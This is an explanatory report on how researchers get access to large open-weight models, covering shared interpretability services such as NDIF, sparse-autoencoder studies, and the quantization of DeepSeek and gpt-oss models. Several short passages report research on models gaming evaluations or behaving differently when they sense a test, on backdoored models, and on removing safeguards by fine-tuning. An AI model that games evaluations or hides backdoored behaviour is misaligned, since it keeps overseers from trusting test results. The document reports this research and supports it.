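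The researcher registers for a key and installs NNsight, a free extension to PyTorch, which is a software library widely used in AI research. NNsight downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face, with the names and shapes of its parts but none of the weights, so any gate the developer has set on Hugging Face also applies to use through NDIF.

Then the researcher writes the experiment on the laptop. In an example for the small Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt is "The truth is the". One line of code sets three neurons (single numbers inside a layer) to 10, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Another line marks the output for saving. Adding the setting "remote=True" sends the experiment to NDIF instead of running it locally.

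In the 2024 design, NNsight records these lines as a graph instead of executing them as it reaches them. The graph lists the operations and the points where each one connects to the model. Many mistakes, such as two lists of numbers with mismatched lengths, can be caught at this stage without using an accelerator. NNsight then writes the graph to a file and sends it to NDIF's server. NDIF splits a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B over many accelerators, so each one receives the complete graph and applies it to the slice of the weights it holds. One machine gathers the results, and the laptop fetches them when it is notified that the job is finished. Since a January 2026 update, described in NDIF's *Releases* (2026), the researcher can watch the job go from queued to running to completed.

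All users share one loaded copy of each model. An experiment may occupy it for a fraction of a second, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, whereas an ordinary supercomputing centre gives each user whole machines for a block of time. The operations in a graph change only the numbers computed during that user's run. Anyone who wants to alter the weights works on a copy, so the shared model stays unchanged. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare the service with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which lets researchers insert any code they like. That makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. For Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, this would require two servers of H100s per person.

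Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how much time sharing saves, using Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a private machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. The model was already loaded on NDIF, but sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

The test experiment was activation patching, a standard method in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The researcher runs the model on two slightly different prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses this method with pairs of short stories. One story includes the character the question asks about, and the other leaves that character out. Patching from the first into the second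 shows where the model carries the missing information.

The server sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving, which matters a good deal for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 126 layers and represents each token between layers as 16,384 numbers. Saving all of these at 16 bits takes about 4 MB per token, or 4 GB for a text of 1,000 tokens. Downloading that much would take over a minute at 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the paper's tests. If the server instead calculates the quantity of interest, such as the difference in probability between two answers, the reply is a few bytes. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations back to the user for every change, and was much slower at patching.

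### What NDIF can hold

As of mid-2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one node with eight H200 accelerators and six nodes with four older A40s each. It marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". "Hot" probably means that a model is always loaded, and "warm" that NDIF loads it on request. The H200 node has 1,128 GB of memory, enough for either Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits, but the two together would need about 1,480 GB.

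A trillion-parameter model would just fit in the node's memory at 8 bits per weight and would fit comfortably at 4, although the service's home page lists no model of that size. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 1,400 GB even at 4 bits, which is more than the node has. Software is another obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute, which published a tool called *vLLM-Lens* in 2026, found that the fast version of NNsight lacked support for the latest models and for one common way of dividing a model among servers.

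Researchers can do small-scale training with NNsight, which can compute gradients and run training loops. For example, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as truthfulness from the model's activations. Retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B by the standard method would take almost six times the memory of the H200 node, so researchers studying how much fine-tuning it takes to remove such a model's safeguards have to use other hardware.

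NDIF's computers are open only to researchers and students who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. Anyone may install NNsight and use it on their own hardware. Researchers cannot study closed models such as Claude this way, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer the same kind of access without releasing its weights.

NSF pays for the service under a research award, and its machines are part of Delta, an NSF-funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy, have supported several of the researchers. According to the service's home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight. Since NNsight also runs locally on small models, that total overstates how many papers used the shared service to study a very large one.

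### Most interpretability research uses weaker models

The models academics study are an indirect sign of which models they can run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a 2024 survey of interpretability research, noted the largest open-weight model in each and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Among papers published since February 2023, the month of LLaMA's release, 60.6% used no model that scored above 40%. Guessing gets 25%, because each question has four options. Few papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

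Better models were available to download for much of that time, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to hardware and engineering. They estimate that a laboratory with A100 or H100 accelerators can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Larger models need several servers, and someone has to make the experiment's code work across all of them. Researchers may also have chosen small models because they are quicker to experiment on, or kept using an old model to check an earlier result. The survey came before much work had been done on Llama 3.1 405B, and the team was building a service to close the gap they describe. The survey is still good evidence that the models researchers usually studied were far behind the frontier, but it is weaker evidence about why.

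*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European trial of a counterpart to NDIF, run at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany on eight A6000 accelerators with 48 GB each. The team received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven countries, partly based on whether their planned experiments would fit the hardware. The largest model, with 70.6 billion parameters, occupied five of the eight accelerators, and a second model took two. The software could not put two models on one accelerator, so the last one held only the smallest version of GPT-2, which needs a quarter of a gigabyte.

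Over six weeks in May and June 2025, demand rose to more than 700 requests in a day. Participants rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, though downloading activations was slow and some jobs crashed when a model spanned several accelerators. The largest model was a stand-in for DeepSeek R1, which has almost ten times as many parameters. It was a version of Llama trained to imitate R1.

### Three looks inside larger models

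In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire studied the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes training sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Many of these components, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise, such as division or going back to correct a mistake. Turning up a feature while the model runs is called steering. For example, turning up the division feature could make R1 divide when prompted to multiply 1,024 by 2.

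R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Goodfire could steer it only after the reasoning had got past a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats the opening as part of the prompt. Turning some features up too far also made R1 return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent, whereas other models usually fixate on the feature and then become incoherent. Goodfire had not investigated either effect systematically. It used its own software and does not name the accelerators, but at 8 bits the weights alone need nine H100s. Because so few researchers could run R1, Goodfire published the autoencoders and databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

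Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* extends the method to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. An autoencoder for a model of this size needs activations from billions of tokens. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer, which took up 33 TB after compression. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken nearly a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, a program built for serving models to many users, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-accelerator node. Ten nodes could finish the job in six hours. Goodfire then showed that it could steer the model's reasoning while the model was writing code, but didn't measure how reliably the steering works.

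Safety researchers at the UK institute built vLLM-Lens to examine models of this size themselves. In a speed test, they ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing examples. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, needed 16 H100s and took 4 minutes 26 seconds. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu with about 745 billion parameters, needed 20 and took 5 minutes 43 seconds. Google's much smaller Gemma 3 27B needed two chips and took just under 2 minutes. Kimi K2.5 used about 18 times as many chip-minutes as Gemma, but all three runs finished in under six minutes. The obstacle for a university is getting 16 connected accelerators at all, and software that works across them.

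*vLLM-Lens* gives a safety reason for studying large models. It cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found evaluation gaming in GLM-5, meaning that the model behaved differently because it took the situation to be a test. They also found that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated, but they did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models.

### Whether small models are good stand-ins

Researchers would need few shared clusters if results on small models carried over to large ones. Methods do seem to carry over fairly well. Goodfire points out that Anthropic developed its sparse autoencoder work in 2023 on a one-layer toy model with 512 neurons, and that the same technique now works on a model with a trillion parameters. NDIF encourages researchers to develop an experiment on a small model at home and then run the same code on a large one.

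Findings carry over less dependably from small models to large ones. Anyone who had looked for evaluation gaming only in small models would have wrongly concluded that open-weight models did not do it. Models of different sizes can also differ in subtler ways. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, and measures layer by layer how well that direction sorts prompts of a new kind. As its title indicates, larger models respond more to what a prompt is about and smaller ones more to how it is laid out. A probe tuned on a small model might therefore learn to recognise multiple-choice formatting and miss a realistic test of a large model.

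Negative results on small models are hard to interpret. Earlier research had found that models with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) could sometimes report having one. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a failure to reproduce this on Google's Gemma 3, and suggests that the original result might have been luck or that Gemma 3 might be too small. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right without testing a larger model.

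GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 differ from smaller models in their training as well as their number of parameters, so none of this proves that size is what matters. R1's odd response to steering may come from its training in step-by-step reasoning, which much smaller models can also have. A better test would compare models that differ in little except size, such as the versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta released with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. NDIF hosts all three. A finding that holds at each size would be reasonably likely to hold for other dense models of the period, but less likely to hold for the mixture-of-experts reasoning models that have since overtaken them. There is no good substitute for examining a particular large model when making safety claims about it.

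### Other public routes

Several governments offer researchers time on public computers. The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists NDIF among the projects that use it. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes similar efforts elsewhere. Britain began taking proposals for its AI Research Resource in July 2025, the European Union has chosen 19 sites for its AI Factories, and India is building a public pool of more than 18,000 accelerators.

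These programmes usually give a researcher whole machines for a limited time, and grants of cloud credit do much the same. That suits fine-tuning, which NDIF can't do for the largest models, but the researcher has to load the model and keep it running. Heithoff and colleagues had trouble with this when they moved their service to a supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University, which had eight accelerators with 192 GB each. Security rules blocked the standard way of packaging the software, so they had to rebuild parts of the software, and time limits on each session meant they couldn't keep a model loaded. Larger public machines work for a team with strong engineers. For example, the UK institute tested vLLM-Lens on Isambard, a British public supercomputer.

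Some American national laboratories run shared copies of open-weight models for their own scientists. Woodie (2026), in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, reports that Argonne's service offers dozens of models, including Gemma, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, to people at the Department of Energy's laboratories and in its Genesis Mission. Brookhaven National Laboratory reports in *The Brookhaven AI Inference (BRAIN) Platform* that its service hosts only American models, which rules out DeepSeek R1, GLM-5 and the Kimi series. These services are built for scientists who want a model's answers rather than its activations.

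Government evaluators have also looked for outside help. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked companies whether they could host newly released open-weight models for its national security reviews. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* says the agency wanted vendors that could get a new model running quickly and would not keep the data from its tests.

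## DeepSeek-R1: one model in many precisions

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B at both 16 and 8 bits per weight. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 at 8 bits only. DeepSeek had trained R1 in that format, so the download was not a compressed copy of a larger release. Within months, others had converted it to 4, 3 and 2 bits. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Its MIT licence lets anyone use it commercially, alter it and train other models on its outputs.

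DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits R1's step-by-step reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever leads to rewarded answers. In mathematics and coding, software can check the answers automatically. A first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its score on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added written examples and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and safe answers. A separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the answers for safety. On R1's model card, DeepSeek reports a score of 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's closed model o1.

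At one byte per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB. A standard server with eight 80 GB accelerators has only 640 GB, so the model doesn't fit even before it caches any text. An owner could link two of these servers or buy one with eight H200s, which have more memory. Hugging Face lists R1 at 685 billion parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* attributes the extra 14 billion to a module that predicts several tokens ahead, which can speed up generation.

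Many organisations wanted to run R1 on a single machine they already had. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*: DeepSeek's own service was often overloaded, and hospitals, banks and government bodies had rules about sending data elsewhere. To fit a model on one machine, organisations could either run R1 with fewer bits per weight or run a smaller model.

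### Six smaller models with R1 in their names

DeepSeek released the smaller models itself, to give more people access with less energy use. It fine-tuned six existing dense models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

| Model | Starting point | Weights in memory | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
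|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 GB | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 28 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 140 GB | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% |

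The scores come from the model card. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The memory figures assume 16 bits per weight for the distilled models and 8 for R1.

None of the six distilled models contains any of R1's weights. A quantized copy of R1 has the same layers and experts as the original, but each weight is slightly off. Distill-Llama-8B has Llama's layers and no experts. It builds on what Llama had already learned, with added training to reason at length in R1's style. The Llama versions are subject to Meta's licence terms as well as DeepSeek's.

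This difference is easy to miss from the names. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, lists the distilled models and the full one together as "deepseek-r1", distinguished only by a size after the name. Even at 2 bits per weight, R1 would take up 168 GB, so people who say they run R1 on a laptop are almost certainly running a distilled model. DeepSeek's undated listing of the family on Hugging Face shows what appear to be 2.47 million recent downloads for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model and 1.21 million for R1. DeepSeek later added another distilled model, made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the reasoning of an updated R1.

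The confusion matters most for safety research. R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward, whereas the model card describes only fine-tuning for the distilled models. If Distill-Llama-8B answers a dangerous question, the cause could be Llama's original training, the fine-tuning or something it copied from R1. R1 itself might refuse the same question. The European interpretability trial at Ansbach used a distilled Llama, so researchers would have to test R1 to know whether the trial's findings apply to it too.

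### Rounding a block of weights by hand

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. Because real weights are mostly small fractions, the software handles them in blocks and stores one scale for each block:

scale = largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign ÷ 7

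Quantization divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. To use the weight later, the software multiplies the stored number by the scale. For example, in a block of six weights where the one furthest from zero is −0.70, the scale is 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
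| −0.13 | −1.3 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The average absolute error is 0.02, and no error can exceed 0.05, which is half the scale. A layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But any weight between 0.35 and 0.45 becomes 0.40, which erases small adjustments from training within that range.

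If a block of 32 four-bit weights shares one 16-bit scale, each weight takes up 4.5 bits on average. Converting weights to a floating-point format, such as R1's 8-bit one, follows the same steps, but the permitted values are closer together near zero.

With fewer bits, each weight can take only a few values. If the same six weights are stored using only −1, 0 and 1, the scale becomes 0.70 and the restored block is 0.70, 0, 0, −0.70, 0, 0. The average error rises from 0.02 to 0.13. Four weights become 0, although one of them, 0.02, was already close to it. The weight of 0.42 grows by two-thirds, to 0.70.

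### Why some weights keep more bits

If the −0.70 in the block had been −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other five weights would all round to zero. Small blocks limit the damage from such an outlier to its neighbours, but a few weights matter so much that rounding them coarsely harms the whole model. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found these "super weights" mainly in the matrices that shrink a layer's intermediate results back to the layer's normal width.

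The parts of a mixture-of-experts model outside the experts keep more bits because this adds little to the file size. The experts hold nearly all the weights, and doubling the precision of a part with 1% of the weights adds about 1% to the file. The attention matrices are small, but every token passes through them, so a rounding error there affects every token.

Community versions of R1 use these differences. Most are in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers as well as on accelerators. A GGUF file contains the model's weights, settings and vocabulary, and records a separate precision for each matrix. A version labelled 4-bit therefore mixes precisions. For example, Q4_K_M stores most of R1's matrices at 4 bits but uses 6 for the output layer and nearly half of the experts' downward matrices, for an average of 4.82 bits per weight.

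Zhao and colleagues designed their own mix of precisions, DQ3_K_M. It stores most of the experts' weights at 3 bits, but uses 6 bits for the down-projection matrices in the first two expert layers and 4 bits for those in every fourth layer after that. It stores attention matrices at 4 or 6 bits. Unsloth applied the same idea at 2 bits.

| Version of R1 | Average bits per weight | File size | Memory per accelerator, of eight | Average score |
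|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 8-bit service | 8 | 625 | too large for 80 GB | 85.82 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.82 | 377 | 71 | 85.24 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.81 | 298 | 61 | 84.28 |
| DQ3_K_M | 3.59 | 281 | 59 | 85.53 |
| Unsloth's 2-bit version | 2.70 | 212 | 50 | 85.02 |

The file sizes in the table seem to be in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than a billion bytes, since 671 billion weights at 4.82 bits each take up 404 billion bytes, or 377 binary gigabytes. The memory column includes room for 32,000 tokens of text. All four compressed versions fit on a server with eight 80 GB accelerators. A server with eight of Huawei's 64 GB Ascend 910B chips can't hold the 4-bit version, but it can hold DQ3_K_M with about 5 GB to spare on each chip.

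Some versions average less than 2 bits per weight. A weight with three possible values carries about 1.58 bits of information (log₂ 3), and Unsloth advertised its smallest version of R1 as "1.58-bit". As in the larger files, sensitive parts keep more bits, so the real average is somewhat higher. Any version under 2 bits takes less than 168 GB. Three 80 GB accelerators or a workstation with enough ordinary memory could hold it, though the model would generate text much more slowly on the workstation.

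### How much accuracy survives

Zhao and colleagues gave each version nine tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. On the shorter tests, they had the model answer every question four times, or eight times for AIME, and averaged the results. The 4-bit version of R1 scored 0.68% lower than DeepSeek's own service, and DQ3_K_M scored 0.34% lower. These gaps are small compared with the noise. AIME scores for one version varied by 3 to 6 points between runs, and a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points.

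DeepSeek's service is also an imperfect baseline for R1, since nobody outside the company could inspect what it was running. The team had a cleaner comparison for Distill-Qwen-32B, because they ran the 16-bit version themselves. The model averaged 79.94 at 16 bits, 79.71 at 8, 79.97 at 4 and 79.40 at 3, so 4-bit storage did not measurably lower its average score on those tests.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) covers other distilled R1 models and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Storing both weights and activations at 8 bits caused no loss. Storing only the weights at 4 bits caused almost none in most cases, though Distill-Llama-8B lost 3.4 points on average with one common method. At 3 bits, both Llama-based versions lost more than 7%. Storing the cache at 4 bits caused no loss, but 3 bits caused severe losses.

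The two studies, which seem to disagree about 3 bits, tested different formats. Llama.cpp's "3-bit" version of R1 averages 3.81 bits per weight. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* used 3-bit weights in groups of 128, which comes to about 3.1 bits per weight if each group has a 16-bit scale. Much of the difference in accuracy could come from the extra 0.7 of a bit and from where llama.cpp uses it.

At 2 bits, the quantization method matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues tested llama.cpp's standard 2-bit version of DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1. Its average score fell from 75.45 to 68.73, and its AIME score fell from 38.3% to 15.4%. An updated V3's average fell from 80.70 to 71.49. Unsloth's 2-bit version of R1 lost only 0.94%, despite having a smaller file than the standard version. This suggests that protecting the right layers matters more than the average number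 of bits. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test Unsloth's method on V3 or the standard method on R1, and R1's long reasoning may give it more chances to recover from an error.

None of these tests measures how a model handles long documents or dangerous requests. The questions are short, though R1's answers could run to 32,768 tokens, and none asks for anything a model should refuse. An error that barely affects a multiple-choice answer might matter more when the model has to find one sentence in a 300-page contract. Quantization can also partly restore behaviour that a developer removed by training. A benchmark average would not reveal this, so evaluators have to test the 4-bit copy itself to find out whether it keeps the model's safeguards.

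### The 2026 models arrive in 4 bits

In April 2026 DeepSeek released preview versions of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and V4-Flash, with 284 billion (13 billion active). V4-Pro was then the largest open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and V4 was the company's first new design since V3. The numerical format also changed. According to a copy of the V4 model card from the hosting company FriendliAI, the base models, which have not been trained as assistants, use 8-bit precision, while the finished models store the experts in 4 bits and most other weights in 8.

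With V4, DeepSeek stopped leaving the rounding to others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the later stages of training simulated 4-bit experts in MXFP4, the format OpenAI had used for gpt-oss, so the weights adjusted to the rounding. During reinforcement learning, the model generated its practice answers with real 4-bit weights, the same form that users would run.

V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as R1, but most are stored at a little over 4 bits each, so its weights take roughly 850 GB, only about a quarter more than R1's. That is too much for eight 80 GB accelerators. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a page for an August update, gives instructions for running it on one server with four NVIDIA GB300 chips, which have much more memory. V4-Flash takes 156 GB and fits easily on an older eight-accelerator server.

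A model stored in 4 bits may run slower on chips that cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running V4-Flash on four such chips, AMD MI250 accelerators with 512 GB of memory in total. The software had to unpack the experts' weights each time it used them. Unpacking the weights, sorting tokens among the experts and keeping the chips in step all added to the usual time spent reading memory.

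Models released in 4 bits leave less room for further compression. One volunteer's page, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, offers only the original 156 GB version and warns that MXFP4 "does not quantize properly". Atomic Chat's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-GGUF* nevertheless offers a later update of the model in thirteen quantized versions from 70 GB to 162 GB, the smallest averaging about 2 bits per weight. Training prepared the weights for 4-bit rounding, but that does not ensure they will work well at 2 bits.

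The limited evidence at 2 bits looks better than the warning implies. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash REAP152 FP4*, a 2-bit version of about 85 GB scored 84.39% on a sample of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. It did much better than two versions that saved memory by deleting some of the 256 experts in each layer and keeping the rest at 4 bits. The size of the 2-bit loss is unknown because there is no score for the original model on the same sample. Changing from one 4-bit format to another lowers accuracy very little. When NVIDIA converted V4-Pro to its own format, NVFP4, the model's score on GPQA Diamond went from 89.49% to 89.33%.

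V4.1 Flash followed in September. According to DeepSeek (2026), it has 552 billion parameters, with 8 billion active for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The model also has 196 billion numbers in lookup tables called Engram, which hold information about short runs of tokens. vLLM is a free program for serving models, and its deployment guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, breaks down the download as follows.

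| Part of V4.1 Flash | Numbers stored | Precision | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, including a module that drafts tokens ahead | 557 billion | 4-bit | 279 GB |
| Engram tables | 197 billion | 8-bit | 197 GB |
| Attention, routers and other matrices | 7 billion | 8-bit | 7 GB |
| First and last layers, small adjustments | 2 billion | 16-bit or 32-bit | 4 GB |
| Scales for the blocks | 24 billion | 8-bit | 24 GB |

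The total is about 511 GB, or 614 GB with a fifth added for running the model. A server with eight H200s has more than enough memory for that. Only a few rows of the Engram tables are needed for each token, so the tables can be moved from the accelerators to ordinary memory, and the model can then run on four H200s.

V4.1 Flash also has a smaller cache. It stores the main cache at 4 bits and shares it between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a size of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, with only a marginal loss in performance from 4-bit caching. At that size, a million tokens need under 1 GB, whereas the far smaller Llama 3 8B uses 17.2 GB for 128,000 tokens. For long documents, a small cache can save more memory than compressing the weights further.

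### Naming the version in a test

A test result applies to one model at one precision, so papers should state both. The usual labels are not specific enough. Hugging Face tags DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash as "8-bit", but nearly three-quarters of its weights are stored in 4 bits. "R1, 4-bit" could mean any of several files, and "R1 8B" is a distilled model, not R1 itself. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) avoids the problem by listing R1, its Q4_K_M version and each distilled model separately among the 22 models it covers.

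A model's performance can also depend on when its weights were released. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek published new weights for V4.1 Flash with the same design and size. By DeepSeek's figures, the update raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks carried out through a computer's command line, from 31.2 to 42.3. This gain is larger than R1's loss at any precision in Zhao and colleagues' tests. vLLM keeps the September weights available for reproducing earlier results.

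With hosted access, the tester may not know which model answered. From 14 September, DeepSeek sent all API requests for V4-Pro to V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, until a replacement was ready. The V4-Pro weights stayed available to download. Other companies that host open models choose their own precision and software, and Moonshot AI built its Kimi Vendor Verifier to check for the resulting differences.

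Comparisons can mislead even when the weights match, because the settings may differ. DeepSeek's API sets "high" reasoning effort to 75 on a scale of 100, while vLLM sets it to 50. Zhao and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they tested V3 on GPQA. DeepSeek had reported 59.1%, but Tencent's hosted copy, nominally the same 8-bit model, scored 52.2%, and the 4-bit file scored 52.0%. Comparing the 4-bit score with DeepSeek's published one would have suggested that quantization lowered the score by seven points, but almost all of that gap was already there at 8 bits.

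## gpt-oss-120b: a 4-bit release tested for misuse beforehand

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It trained them for 4-bit storage and published them in no other precision. DeepSeek did much the same with V4 eight months later, but other people had made the 4-bit copies of its earlier model, R1, after that model's release. Before publishing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

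Both models are mixtures of experts. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion, 3.6 billion of them active. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger runs on a single 80 GB accelerator and the smaller on a device with 16 GB of memory. Anyone can download them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

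OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 80.1% for the larger model on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. R1 scored 71.5%, although its weights take up ten times the memory. The factual knowledge of gpt-oss-120b is weaker. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 16.8% correctly, compared with 23.4% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini.

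### How MXFP4 stores a weight

Seven companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft, developed the MXFP4 format. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a 4-bit number for each weight plus one scale for every 32 weights.

One of the four bits holds the sign, two hold an exponent E (from 0 to 3) and one holds a fraction bit M (0 or 1). The value is

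± 2^(E − 1) × (1 + M ÷ 2), or ± M ÷ 2 when E is 0

This gives eight possible sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Including the signs, there are 15 different values, because plus zero and minus zero are the same. As in R1's 8-bit format, the values are closer together near zero.

The shared scale takes 8 bits and is always a power of two. In the basic method, the software finds the weight furthest from zero, takes the largest power of two that does not exceed its absolute value, and divides that by 4 to get the scale. It then divides and rounds the weights as in the R1 example. In that example's six-weight block, the weight furthest from zero is −0.70, so the power of two is 0.5 and the scale is 0.125.

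| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Stored | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 3.36 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.045 |
| −0.13 | −1.04 | −1 | −0.125 | +0.005 |
| 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | −0.0075 |
| −0.70 | −5.6 | −6 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.28 | 2.24 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

The average error is 0.026, slightly larger than the 0.02 from evenly spaced values, but −0.13 and 0.07 come out more accurately. The method can also clip large weights. If the largest weight in the block were 0.98, the scale would still be 0.125, and dividing by it would give 7.84. The format's largest value is 6, so the weight would come back as 0.75. The standard lets developers choose the scale in other ways to avoid this.

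Using only powers of two as scales reduces the computation needed. *Cruella* (2026), a paper on chip design, explains that multiplying by a power of two only changes a number's exponent, so a chip can apply the scale by addition. A block of 32 weights takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight.

OpenAI used MXFP4 only for the experts. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* lists the attention matrices, the routers and the first and last layers among the parts that stay at 16 bits. Readers can therefore use the parameter counts in the model card to check the published file sizes.

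| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Expert weights, at 4.25 bits | 114.71 billion, 60.9 GB | 19.12 billion, 10.2 GB |
| Other weights, at 16 bits | 2.12 billion, 4.2 GB | 1.80 billion, 3.6 GB |
| Calculated total | 65.2 GB | 13.8 GB |
| Published size | 65.3 GB | 13.7 GB |

OpenAI publishes the sizes as 60.8 and 12.8 binary gigabytes, which the table converts to decimal gigabytes. The 15 weight files in the Hugging Face repository for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* also add up to 65.3 GB. The whole repository is 196 GB, apparently because it holds three copies of the model for different software, and a user needs only one.

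An 80 GB chip has nearly 15 GB left for the cache. Half of the model's layers use only the last 128 tokens, which keeps the cache small. At 16 bits, the cache for a text of the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, takes about 4.8 GB, so one chip has room for two or three such texts at once.

### What OpenAI kept back

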